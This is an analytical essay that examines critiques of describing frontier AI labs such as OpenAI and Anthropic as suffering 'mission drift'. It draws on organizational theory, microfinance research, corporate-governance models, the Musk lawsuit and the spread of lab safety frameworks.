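# Critiques of the Mission-Drift Account of Frontier AI Labs

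## What mission drift means and how it came to be applied to AI labs

Frontier AI labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to develop the technology safely and for the good of humanity, and both companies now sell it in fierce competition with each other and with much larger firms. Journalists and legal scholars often describe this change as mission drift, an organization's movement away from its stated purpose. The phrase comes from research on charities and social enterprises, where it usually implies that the movement was gradual and unintended. Critics think the term fits AI labs badly. Some say the missions were never definite enough to drift from, or that revenue helps the labs pursue them. Others think imitation and competition explain the labs' conduct better,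 or suspect that the safety mission was partly for show.

### Hybrid organizations and drift

A hybrid organization pursues a social purpose and commercial income at the same time. In *The governance of social enterprises*, Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014) described such organizations as part charity and part business at their core, which makes them answerable for both social and commercial performance, and to several groups with different interests. They gave governing boards the job of reconciling the two aims to avoid mission drift. They also distinguished differentiated hybrids from integrated ones. A differentiated hybrid runs one line of work for profit and another for its social mission, while an integrated hybrid pursues both through a single activity (Wolf and Mair, 2019). An AI lab looks closer to the integrated type, since the model it sells is also the one it has promised to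 make safe. That makes drift harder to spot than in a museum that neglects its collection for its gift shop.

*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) offers a general theory of mission drift, which it defines as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image, meaning what they take to be central and distinctive about it. The paper distinguishes this perception from "inconsistent action" within the organization, which is a break with its own earlier pattern of behaviour. Such breaks become more likely when people in and around the organization hold conflicting and changing values.

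According to Grimes and colleagues, outsiders judge an organization's break with its past by whether the organization still seems authentic and whether it seems responsive to the world around it. Visible planning by leaders protects the appearance of authenticity. When Google moved into robotics and biotechnology, for example, audiences mostly saw a deliberate extension of the search company they knew. A change to the core of the business, such as its main customers or what it offers them, tends to look responsive, while a peripheral change does not.

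So inconsistent action can be healthy adaptation, and a company can fail because it keeps doing what it has always done. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, did not rent DVDs online until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded, and in the meantime it tried to buy its main rival in the old business. *Drifting effectively* (2019), from Cambridge Judge Business School, quotes Grimes's caution that the study does not advocate drift for its own sake.

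The theory also predicts that changes to the core are most common when an organization has so few resources of its own that funders can dictate terms, or so many that nobody constrains its experiments. A lab that has raised billions of dollars and needs billions more could arguably fit either description. However, the corporate examples in *Anchors Aweigh* were chosen with the outcome already known, so they illustrate the theory rather than test it.

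Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that the theory blurs drift into ordinary strategic change. Earlier researchers had meant something slow and unintentional, which people often recognized only in retrospect. Nor did they accept that planning softens the verdict on an organization with a single mission, because other research suggests that audiences punish deliberate departures more harshly than accidental ones. (They also objected to the assumption that an organization has one clear mission.)

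### The microfinance case

The best-studied example of drift is microfinance, the business of making very small loans to poor people. Muhammad Yunus founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh in 1983 to make such loans, especially to women. As other lenders turned commercial, researchers asked whether they still served the poor, and most measured this by average loan size. Armendáriz and Szafarz, in a chapter for *The Handbook of Microfinance*, treat loan size as a proxy for poverty because people with smaller loans are likely to be poorer.

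Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, applied the measure to 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agencies' data from 1998 to 2008. They found no drift in the industry as a whole. Adjusted for purchasing power, the average loan was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Group lending and rural lending, two other signs of service to the poor, had increased, and only the lenders' preference for women had weakened.

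Mersland and Strøm's regressions showed, however, that individual lenders' average loan size rose with both profit per client and cost per client. If we leave out deposits and risk, which the full model includes, a lender's average loan must equal its cost per client plus its profit per client, divided by the margin it earns on each dollar lent. For example, a hypothetical lender with a 20% margin and costs of $60 per client breaks even on an average loan of $300. To make $20 of profit per client, it must either raise the average loan to $400 or cut its costs to $40 per client. Seeking more profit therefore pushes a lender toward larger loans and richer clients, while lower costs let it keep making smaller loans to poorer ones. Mersland and Strøm found that cost mattered more than profit.

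The measure is imperfect because a loan may grow when an existing client prospers, which doesn't mean the lender has turned away from the poor. The sample also consists of lenders that sought a rating, mainly to get outside funding, so it may not represent other lenders. And *Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), which used 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries, did find signs of drift among those that were commercializing rapidly. Their loans were growing as the mix of clients changed. Both findings can be true, since a rapidly commercializing minority can drift without shifting the industry average.

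Yunus had that minority in mind. The Mexican lender Compartamos sold shares to the public in 2007, which brought a handful of people $450 million, and SKS Microfinance in India followed in 2010. In *Sacrificing Microcredit for Megaprofits* (New York Times, 2011), Yunus complained that microcredit had produced "its own breed of loan sharks". He called commercialization a terrible wrong turn and a sign of "mission drift", in a passage reproduced in GOOD's *Muhammad Yunus Responds to Microcredit Loan Shark Claims*. MicroCapital, a microfinance news service, summarized his argument that investors expect profits, which borrowers then pay for through higher interest rates.

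Yunus's opponents answered that the poor needed outside investors. Financial Access Initiative's *Challenging Dr Yunus* described the pursuit of profit to attract outside capital as the orthodoxy that Yunus was attacking. *Mission Drift of Large MFIs?* (2010) had already defended big commercial lenders, which reach most of the world's microfinance clients, offer a wider choice at lower cost and serve a larger proportion of women. According to Varendh-Mansson and colleagues, Yunus's criticism receded in response to such arguments. This shows that the arguments were persuasive, but not that they were right, because a lender can reach more people and still treat them worse, which a count of clients would not reveal.

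### Amoral drift

Legal scholars who write about AI labs mostly draw on another version of the idea, which the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) developed for publicly traded companies in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They imagined a founder who sells her company and wonders how it will behave afterwards. The new board can choose a "clean" or a "dirty" course of action. The dirty course earns more, but the damage it does to other people exceeds the extra profit. Shareholders care about the damage to varying degrees, and only when they feel responsible for it.

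In their numerical example the clean company earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 while doing $60 of damage. A shareholder whose vote could settle the matter chooses clean if the weight he puts on damage, from 0 to 1, is greater than the extra profit divided by the damage. Here that is 50/60, or five sixths. Suppose that most shareholders are this scrupulous. A takeover can still turn the company dirty:

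1. Investors expect clean conduct, so the whole company is worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares on sale at a price that values it at, say, $120. He announces that once he holds more than half of them he will force out everyone else at a price that values it at $110.
2. No shareholder owns enough to decide the outcome, so none feels much responsibility for it. If the bid fails, those who sold at the higher price can buy back at the lower one. If it succeeds, they have avoided the forced sale at $110. Selling is the better choice either way.
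3. The bidder gets the company for about $120, runs it the dirty way and collects $150.
4. A board that wants to keep control sees this coming and turns to profit itself, because a company already worth $150 offers such a bidder nothing to gain.

Well-meaning buyers do not take over dirty companies to clean them up, because they would have to pay $150 for a company that would be worth $100 afterward. Hart and Zingales speak of a drift because of this asymmetry. Without restrictions on takeovers, public companies move toward indifference and do not move back.

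They conceded that amoral drift "may be less serious than it once was". Delaware courts have made it hard to force out remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and the defences known as poison pills in effect require a bidder to win a vote first, which gives scrupulous shareholders a say. They attributed the drift that remains to a belief among many boards and fund managers, which they considered mistaken, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

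Competition does not always make things worse in the model. When rivals push the price below the cost of clean production, the profit from dirty production also shrinks, so shareholders give up less by refusing it, even if refusal means closing down. Hart and Zingales left open the harder case, in which a single rival has already switched to dirty production. They asked whether it is acceptable to do something bad that others would do anyway.

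They also reviewed protections a founder might choose, including shares with extra votes, a board that picks its own successors, ownership by a charitable foundation, and a mission statement in the charter. They doubted that anyone could successfully sue a board for neglecting a mission statement, so they wondered how well the benefit corporation, a for-profit form whose legal duties include a social purpose, would work.

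### From public companies to AI labs

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, describes several of these protections that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm under the nonprofit board, with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it said this arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Anthropic is also a PBC. In September 2023 it published an account of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares. Anthropic's May 2024 charter allows the trust to use those shares to elect three of five directors after the company reaches a funding threshold or a fixed date passes.

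Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, was the first to apply amoral drift to AI companies. He did so in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as saying of a watertight structure that "no corporate planner has come up with one." Matteo Gatti, reviewing the article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2024, explained the mechanism. Microsoft could not vote the board out, but it could hire Altman and his key colleagues, which would have come close to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Tallarita also said that a company with a perfect ban on profit-seeking would attract less capital than rivals with vaguer rules.

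*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* acknowledges that this differs from a hostile bid for a public company. Hart and Zingales were thinking of dispersed shareholders, whereas the labs were private, and the pressure at OpenAI came from what the chapter calls superstakeholders, employees and suppliers who have a stake in the profits and provide something the lab cannot do without. The term "amoral drift" therefore applied to the labs better than the model did. The chapter's evidence was also stronger for OpenAI, where it cited the events of November 2023 and the planned conversion, than for Anthropic, where it offered mostly a forecast.

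By 2026 the word "drift" had become common in press coverage of AI labs. In May, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, Axios' *The death of AI idealism* said the whole industry had "drifted" from its altruistic origin story. It reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that he had endorsed the original promise to be free from the need for financial returns, and that his own stake might now be worth more than $20 billion. It also reported that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits to the use of its models in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that rivals had accepted the terms Anthropic refused. Anthropic's refusal, which led to its blacklisting, is hard to reconcile with drift there, whatever the episode suggests about its rivals. Some scholars now worry that labs could put the mission too far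 ahead of investors. Governance Intelligence reports that Fried and Reiter, in a 2026 paper on the two labs, think critics have paid too little attention to directors who might sacrifice investors to the mission.

### Three assumptions behind the diagnosis

Saying that a lab has drifted assumes that it started with a definite mission. Microfinance lenders nearly did, because lending to the poor implies making small loans. Researchers could therefore track loan sizes from year to year, and Mersland and Strøm found that the popular accusation of drift did not hold for the industry as a whole. Nobody has a comparable measure for a mission such as benefiting humanity.

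The word "drift" also suggests a gradual and unintended departure. OpenAI announced and defended its changes of legal form, and even the board in Hart and Zingales's model turns to profit knowingly. Anyone who follows Grimes and colleagues can call a planned change drift, but then the word no longer implies that people failed to notice the change.

The remaining assumption is that the organization could have resisted the drift. Research on social enterprises offers plenty of advice on how to do this. For example, *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) recommends keeping commercial and social work in separate parts of the organization, or selecting and socializing staff with care. Such advice is useful if the organization's own choices cause the drift, but if rivals' actions cause it, a lab with better governance may lose its staff and investors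 to a lab with worse governance.

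## Whether the founding missions were definite, and whether revenue serves them

### Three kinds of mission

We can't judge how far an organization has moved without knowing where it started. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues thought the starting point was harder to identify than Grimes and his co-authors had assumed, and they sorted missions into three types. An organization with a singular mission has one purpose. One with segregated missions gives each of its several purposes its own operating unit. One with an integrated mission tries to combine several purposes into a coherent whole.

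Drift from a single mission is fairly easy to recognize. When missions are segregated, different audiences watch different units, so one group may see a decision as faithful while another sees it as a betrayal. An integrated mission leaves "no clear referent for assessing drift", because people can judge a change against either goal or against the relationship between them. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that begins to spend more on scientific research may be drifting away from selling technology, or it may be investing in better products to sell later. People's conclusions depend on their "theory of integration", or how they think one goal is supposed to serve the other.

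For an AI lab, that theory is usually that selling frontier models pays for the work of making such models safe. Whether people count a successful product as progress on the mission or as drift depends on whether they accept this theory, even if they agree on every fact about the product. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also expected leaders of integrated organizations to win acceptance for deliberate changes more easily, since they can explain how a change serves both goals. But they were predicting what persuades audiences, and a lab with a bad theory could win that acceptance as easily as a lab with a good one.

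In *Beyond hybridity* (2020), Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied that their original article had already answered the objection. Their subtitle attributes "values complexity" to all organizations, not only hybrids. They also kept their view that drift depends on what people perceive. This view does not require a fixed starting point, because people can perceive a break even if the founders promised nothing. It also makes drift a weaker accusation, since a lab that kept its word can still seem to have drifted to people who expected too much of it.

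In its older sense, "drift" is unintended, so a board that votes to change its company's legal form has not drifted, even if the vote was unwise. Still, a series of deliberate decisions can produce an outcome that nobody chose. A board might approve a for-profit arm one year and a very large investor the next, each for a good reason, and never ask whether it would have accepted the final arrangement at the start.

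### OpenAI's founding record

OpenAI's founders committed it, in its December 2015 certificate of incorporation, to seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", but they did not settle who would decide when that was. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, describe openness as one of two founding principles, alongside safe development for everyone's benefit. They trace the move away from openness in practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. A year later it offered GPT-3 only for payment and kept the model's inner workings secret. OpenAI can answer that open-sourcing those models was not applicable, and such a broad qualification would make a breach very hard to prove.

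By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which OpenAI published while Musk was suing it, reproduces notes of a call about the change. Musk wanted to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be a "B-corp or C-corp", meaning a benefit corporation or an ordinary company. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, offered "one formulation" of the mission, which was to minimize existential risk by building friendly AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). So almost two years after the founding, OpenAI's leaders were still trying out versions of the mission.

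OpenAI says that everyone agreed on a for-profit structure and that the talks failed because Musk demanded full control. Musk's lawyers acknowledged the talks but stressed his condition that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission, and they accused his co-founders of hiding their plans. They quoted Brockman's private notes from November 2017, in which he worried that if the founders professed commitment to the nonprofit and were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replies that this worry was why Brockman and Sutskever refused to make the commitment. OpenAI chose these extracts and had an interest in winning the lawsuit. They are still good evidence that Musk was open to a for-profit company in 2017, but not that he would have accepted the one OpenAI later built.

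The nonprofit's annual tax returns offer a more regular record, because each must describe its mission, and the tax authorities can use the description to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording from 2016 to 2024. In the first version, OpenAI aimed to develop "digital intelligence" in whatever way would probably do humanity as a whole the most good, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It then made these changes:

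| Tax year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Removed the wish to build AI as part of a larger community and to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Shortened "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaced helping the world to build safe AI with developing and deploying it itself |
| 2022 | Added that AI should "safely" benefit humanity |
| 2024 | Cut everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

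The word "safely" had been in OpenAI's mission statement only since 2022 when it was deleted in 2024, not in every earlier return as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. OpenAI had, however, written of "safe AI technology" from the beginning. Gioino also lists six versions of the statement, which makes five changes, not six. Alnoor Ebrahim, the nonprofit scholar who first noticed the deletion, wrote that it signalled that OpenAI prioritised profit over safety, and that it would now be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI's position is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

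That defence is fair for the goal itself, because nobody could say exactly what benefiting humanity required in 2016 either. But the early wording also contained commitments that an outsider could check, the clearest being freedom from the need for financial return. OpenAI kept that commitment in its tax filings up to and including the one for 2023, four years after it had begun offering investors returns of up to 100 times their money. It could argue that the nonprofit itself remained unconstrained, since it still controlled the for-profit arm. Even so, OpenAI eventually dropped the commitments that could be checked and kept only the broad goal, which nobody could measure.

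Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle what the founders had promised. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken a commitment to remain a nonprofit, and sought $150 billion and the unwinding of its for-profit structure. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had missed a three-year deadline. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form and did not decide the allegations themselves.

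Musk called this a "calendar technicality". The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him promising to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle there, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling on appeal. Murray and Andhov expect any appeal to stay limited to the timing question, and think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations.

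The verdict that Musk sued too late in 2024 implies that he knew or should have known about any breach by roughly 2021. That fits an open change of course better than a gradual drift that people notice only in retrospect.

### Anthropic's purpose and its early assurances

Critics have less basis for accusing Anthropic of departing from its legal purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. This describes an activity, developing advanced AI, whereas OpenAI's current mission is an outcome that a lab could in principle serve by building nothing. Releasing a more powerful model therefore departs from Anthropic's purpose only if the release is irresponsible, and the wording includes no test of responsibility. Because the purpose is to develop AI, critics also doubt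 that it leaves much room for a pause.

The case for mission drift is stronger when it rests on what Anthropic's leaders told people in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would train models at or near the frontier for safety research, but release only its second-best ones and let a competitor move first. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors on most common benchmarks. Some employees reportedly said later that holding back had never been an explicit commitment and had only reflected the company's priorities at the time.

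Without a record of the conversations, it is hard to know whether Amodei overpromised or his listeners read too much into what he said. Anthropic's published position was softer, saying in 2023 that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, put safety research ahead of release, and begun deploying the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If the employees are right, this episode comes closest to the older meaning of drift, because a priority lapsed without any announcement and outsiders worked it out afterwards.

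Other critics think Anthropic did not drift from its mission, because its founders had favoured moderate acceleration from the start. Much of the evidence comes from their time at OpenAI. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, recounts how Amodei pushed to scale up GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which he wanted to train on 10,000 advanced chips. One of his arguments was that stronger models would help alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Before leaving OpenAI, he and colleagues also published a paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. According to the essay, that paper made academic researchers realise that AGI was plausible.

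On this view, the founders always meant to build fast and release carefully, so there was no slower course to abandon. This explains the scaling well, but it explains the delay in releasing Claude less well, unless the caution was only ever a matter of timing. Even *What just happened?* gives Anthropic credit for that delay. The view is also a weak defence, because it clears Anthropic of drifting by attributing to its founders a strategy that some of their early supporters did not know they were backing.

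### Revenue as a means to the mission

Suppose that a lab's mission was definite, and that safety came first. The lab could still say that it sells products for the sake of safety:

1. Some dangers appear only in very capable models, and some safety techniques work only on large ones, so safety researchers need access to frontier models.
2. Building those models takes billions of dollars.
3. Donors will not give that much.
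4. A lab that wants to do the research must therefore attract investors, who expect revenue.

This resembles the commercial microlenders' argument that only outside capital would let them reach enough poor people. Anthropic made the first point in 2023, adding that safety-minded researchers who worked only on weak models would slow vital research. OpenAI's founders had reached the third point by 2017. In the notes OpenAI published, Brockman recorded Musk's complaint that he had supplied 70% of the cash while others named on the website had given nothing. Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw a figure of $10 billion.

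In the same notes, Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that extra money would not make the work go faster at that point. So when he and Sutskever concluded that they "truly want the b-corp", they were acting on a forecast, since donations had not yet run out.

The founders' forecast of how much money they would need was good, and if anything too low. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That implies costs of about $21 billion in three months, twice what its founders had once expected to need in total. It is difficult to imagine any group of donors covering costs of that size.

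But by those figures, customers covered less than half of the costs. For now, revenue also helps persuade investors to pay for the rest, and those investors will want more revenue. Anthropic has taken on large obligations too. Rolfes (2026), an analyst at PitchBook, cites its $47 billion in annualized revenue as evidence that no AI company heading for the stock market has a stronger business. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counts more than $180 billion in announced commitments to buy computing power, nearly four years of revenue at that rate, and found no public audited accounts as of 6 September 2026. With commitments that large, a company that first sought revenue as a means to its mission comes to need it to survive. It cannot easily give up revenue when the mission requires it to, because it will presumably still owe the money.

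The argument also justifies only as much commerce as the safety work needs, and there is little evidence on whether the labs keep to that limit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic regularly discloses what share of its money or computing power goes to safety. The best-known figure comes from a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Even if OpenAI had honoured the pledge, the share would have shrunk as the company's total computing power grew. A tenfold increase, for example, would have reduced it to 2%.

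OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and his co-leader Jan Leike resigned. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never gave it close to the promised 20%. In the one case where a lab attached a number to the revenue argument, more money and computing power for the lab did not produce the promised amount for safety. This does not refute the argument, since OpenAI may have done safety work elsewhere in the company.

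Even a published percentage would be hard to interpret, because the same work can count as both safety research and product development. *What just happened?* cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed it as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into usable chatbots. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the method at OpenAI, has argued that it mattered little to ChatGPT's success, and that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. Against this, the essay cites OpenAI's finding that its evaluators preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to those from a model over 100 times larger trained without it. That comparison supports the claim that the method made models more useful, but it doesn't show how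 much later ChatGPT would have arrived without it.

In another version of the argument, profits fund good works directly. OpenAI valued its foundation's stake in the company at about $130 billion in January 2026 and expects the foundation to become the best-resourced nonprofit in history. The public would benefit greatly if the foundation spent the money well. However, the foundation is also supposed to control the company, and any restraint it imposes could reduce the value of its own stake.

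### Telling a faithful lab from one that rationalizes

Critics of Anthropic have pointed out that its conduct is compatible with two situations. Its leaders may still be pursuing the mission, with each surprising decision being the best available way to do so. Or they may have stopped pursuing it reliably and become good at explaining why every commercially convenient step is necessary. The same could be said of OpenAI. Employees hear the internal explanations, but those would sound convincing in either case.

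A coordinated deception seems unlikely at Anthropic, where many of the staff are the sort of people who left OpenAI in protest. It is more plausible that sincere leaders come to believe what suits them. *What just happened?* describes something like this among alignment researchers, who could always construct a scenario in which the work they wanted to do made the world safer. One such argument, about "overhangs", was that if AI progress lagged behind the supply of computing power, it might later catch up in a dangerous jump, so it was safer to move quickly now. According to *What just happened?*, Altman made this argument too, then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply. It concludes that the argument had never been his real motive. He may instead have changed his mind, but a reason that someone drops once it becomes inconvenient probably had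 little influence on them.

Raising money is therefore almost no evidence either way, since a faithful lab and a rationalizing lab would both do it. Useful evidence has to be more likely from one than from the other. If a faithful lab would refuse a certain lucrative contract 60% of the time and a rationalizing one 20%, a refusal should move someone from even odds to three to one in favour of faithfulness. On this reasoning, Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms both count in its favour, although a lab that trades on its reputation for safety might also accept some losses to protect it. Investors' expectations are another clue. Axios suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because of its public-benefit duties, which would mean they expect the mission to cost them money.

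If a lab's leaders are honestly learning, they should sometimes find reasons to go slower or earn less, so it is suspicious if every change of mind favours growth. It isn't proof, though, because a single discovery, such as how expensive frontier models would be, could push many decisions the same way.

*What just happened?* recommends that people state in advance the beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit when events prove them wrong. A lab that defends its revenue as a means to safety could publish what share of its computing power will go to safety research as sales grow, and say what result would make it stop training larger models. Anthropic partly did this in 2023, when it said it would sound the alarm if the evidence suggested that safety techniques could not prevent catastrophe. Its critics complain that it has never explained what evidence would be enough.

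## Imitation among labs and the charge of safety-washing

A lab's own explanations can't settle whether it is still faithful to its mission, so some critics compare it with other labs. If companies with different founders and different promises come to behave alike, the cause is probably the environment they share rather than a change of values at any one of them.

### How organizations in one field grow alike

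This argument usually starts from *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983). The sociologist Max Weber had argued that bureaucracy spread because it was efficient. DiMaggio and Powell thought efficiency had stopped being the main reason. Corporations and governments were already bureaucratic, yet organizations kept converging through processes that "make organizations more similar without necessarily making them more efficient". They called this convergence institutional isomorphism and described three forms. Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and the need to look legitimate, as when an organization adapts to a law or to a funder's wishes. In mimetic isomorphism, an organization that doesn't know what will work copies one that seems successful. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, whose members take the same training and habits to each new employer.

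Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, retells a case that DiMaggio and Powell observed firsthand. WNET, New York's public television station, relied on government money that the Reagan administration had slashed, so it had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. The station had many small, autonomous departments, and consultants, who spread the same few models from client to client, suggested a more top-down structure. WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster. This could happen without anyone there losing faith in public television, and without the new structure working better than the old one.

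According to DiMaggio and Powell, organizations copy successful ones more when their own goals are ambiguous and when nobody is sure how to achieve them. A field also converges faster when it has few models to choose from. AI safety fits this description well, since "benefiting humanity" is an ambiguous goal and nobody knows which precautions would prevent a catastrophe. The vagueness of the founding missions, which is a separate objection to the drift diagnosis, therefore also helps explain why labs would imitate each other.

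### The spread of safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks and says that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This looks like mimetic isomorphism, but governments were also pressing companies to publish such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to do so, so the later adopters were keeping a promise to governments as well as copying a rival.

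Governments then began to require safety frameworks. California's SB 53 already obliges large developers to publish them, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's AI Act, so the labs helped to write rules they must now follow. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that powerful organizations routinely do this. Car makers, for example, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car, and their rivals must then compete under those standards. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, alongside the voluntary policy that helped to inspire them.

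Staff also carry ideas between labs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike joined Anthropic in the same month he resigned from OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, had earlier sat on OpenAI's board. But a few well-known cases can't show how much of the resemblance between labs comes from staff moves. Such moves can also make labs less alike. If the people most worried about safety leave one lab for another, the first lab loses its internal critics to the second.

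The labs' legal structures are a more direct sign of imitation. When Sam Altman explained in May 2025 why OpenAI's for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, he noted that this had become the standard structure for labs such as Anthropic and xAI. Wide adoption is weak evidence of whether the structure will protect a lab's mission.

Some critics conclude that outsiders should treat the labs as ordinary corporations. They argue that a lab's origins are a poor guide to its future conduct, and that outsiders should rely on its founders' good character no more than they would on that of a bank's founders. This advice is useful because outsiders can follow it without knowing the founders' motives. It is less useful for predicting what a lab will do, because both ordinary corporations and labs differ a good deal among themselves.

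### Competition and shared technology

DiMaggio and Powell distinguished institutional isomorphism from competitive isomorphism. Summarizing the theory in a lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) said that if competition is fierce and organizations survive by performance, those in the same niche will become similar even without institutional pressure. Institutional mechanisms matter where these conditions don't hold, and even there they need a well-structured field, together with common regulation, ambiguous success or an active profession.

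The market for AI models meets the condition of fierce competition. Customers can compare prices and benchmark scores, so we don't need a theory of legitimacy to explain why the labs sell similar chatbots and coding agents. Shared technology would produce much of this similarity even without rivalry. Once researchers found that larger models trained on more data performed better, every lab that wanted the best model needed the same scarce chips and very large investors to pay for them. Competition and shared technology can therefore explain most of what people call drift, including the turn to revenue and the faster releases, with little appeal to imitation.

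Customers can hardly tell whether a safety framework lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the market does little to select the good ones. This leaves room for the mechanisms that DiMaggio and Powell described. But labs may also write similar frameworks because they face similar problems. Two labs that both fear their models could help someone make a biological weapon will both test for it. Copying would be easier to demonstrate if companies repeated each other's arbitrary choices, such as exactly where to set a threshold. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 loosening of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own. That would be another possible sign of copying, but competition would also push companies toward cheaper policies, so it wouldn't quite distinguish copying from competition.

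The theory is less able to explain the differences that remain among labs. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, called sociologists' focus on convergence one-sided because it overlooks institutions that develop in divergent ways. Powell's own list of objections includes the question of what happens when the three mechanisms conflict. The Pentagon's dispute with the labs looks like such a case. The Pentagon, a powerful customer, pushed the labs to accept its terms, while many safety researchers' professional norms presumably pushed the other way. Anthropic refused and its rivals accepted. The theory can describe both outcomes afterwards, but we could not have used it to predict which lab would do what.

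### Decoupling

Companies can copy a policy without following it. Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organization's formal structure, meaning its offices, goals and written rules, from its day-to-day work. Organizations adopt some of their rules because outsiders expect them. A No Smoking rule, for example, helps a company avoid charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Following every such rule would interfere with the work, so organizations keep their formal structure separate from what they do. They leave their goals vague, delegate to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, aim to treat patients rather than to cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. It allows organizations in one industry to look alike on paper while doing quite different things.

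Meyer and Rowan expected a smaller gap between an organization's formal policies and its practice where outsiders can easily judge its output. Outsiders can check whether a model writes working code, but they can't observe a catastrophe that a policy prevented. We should therefore expect a lab to manage its safety policies more loosely than its products, even if the same people are in charge of both.

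Anthropic's framework has some of the features that make decoupling possible. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its risk reports, which outsiders review only under narrow conditions. They call this "grading its own homework". Anthropic answers that there are no well-established organizations to do broader reviews, and a third party does check each year whether it has followed its main procedures. That check could catch skipped steps, but it wouldn't show whether the procedures are effective.

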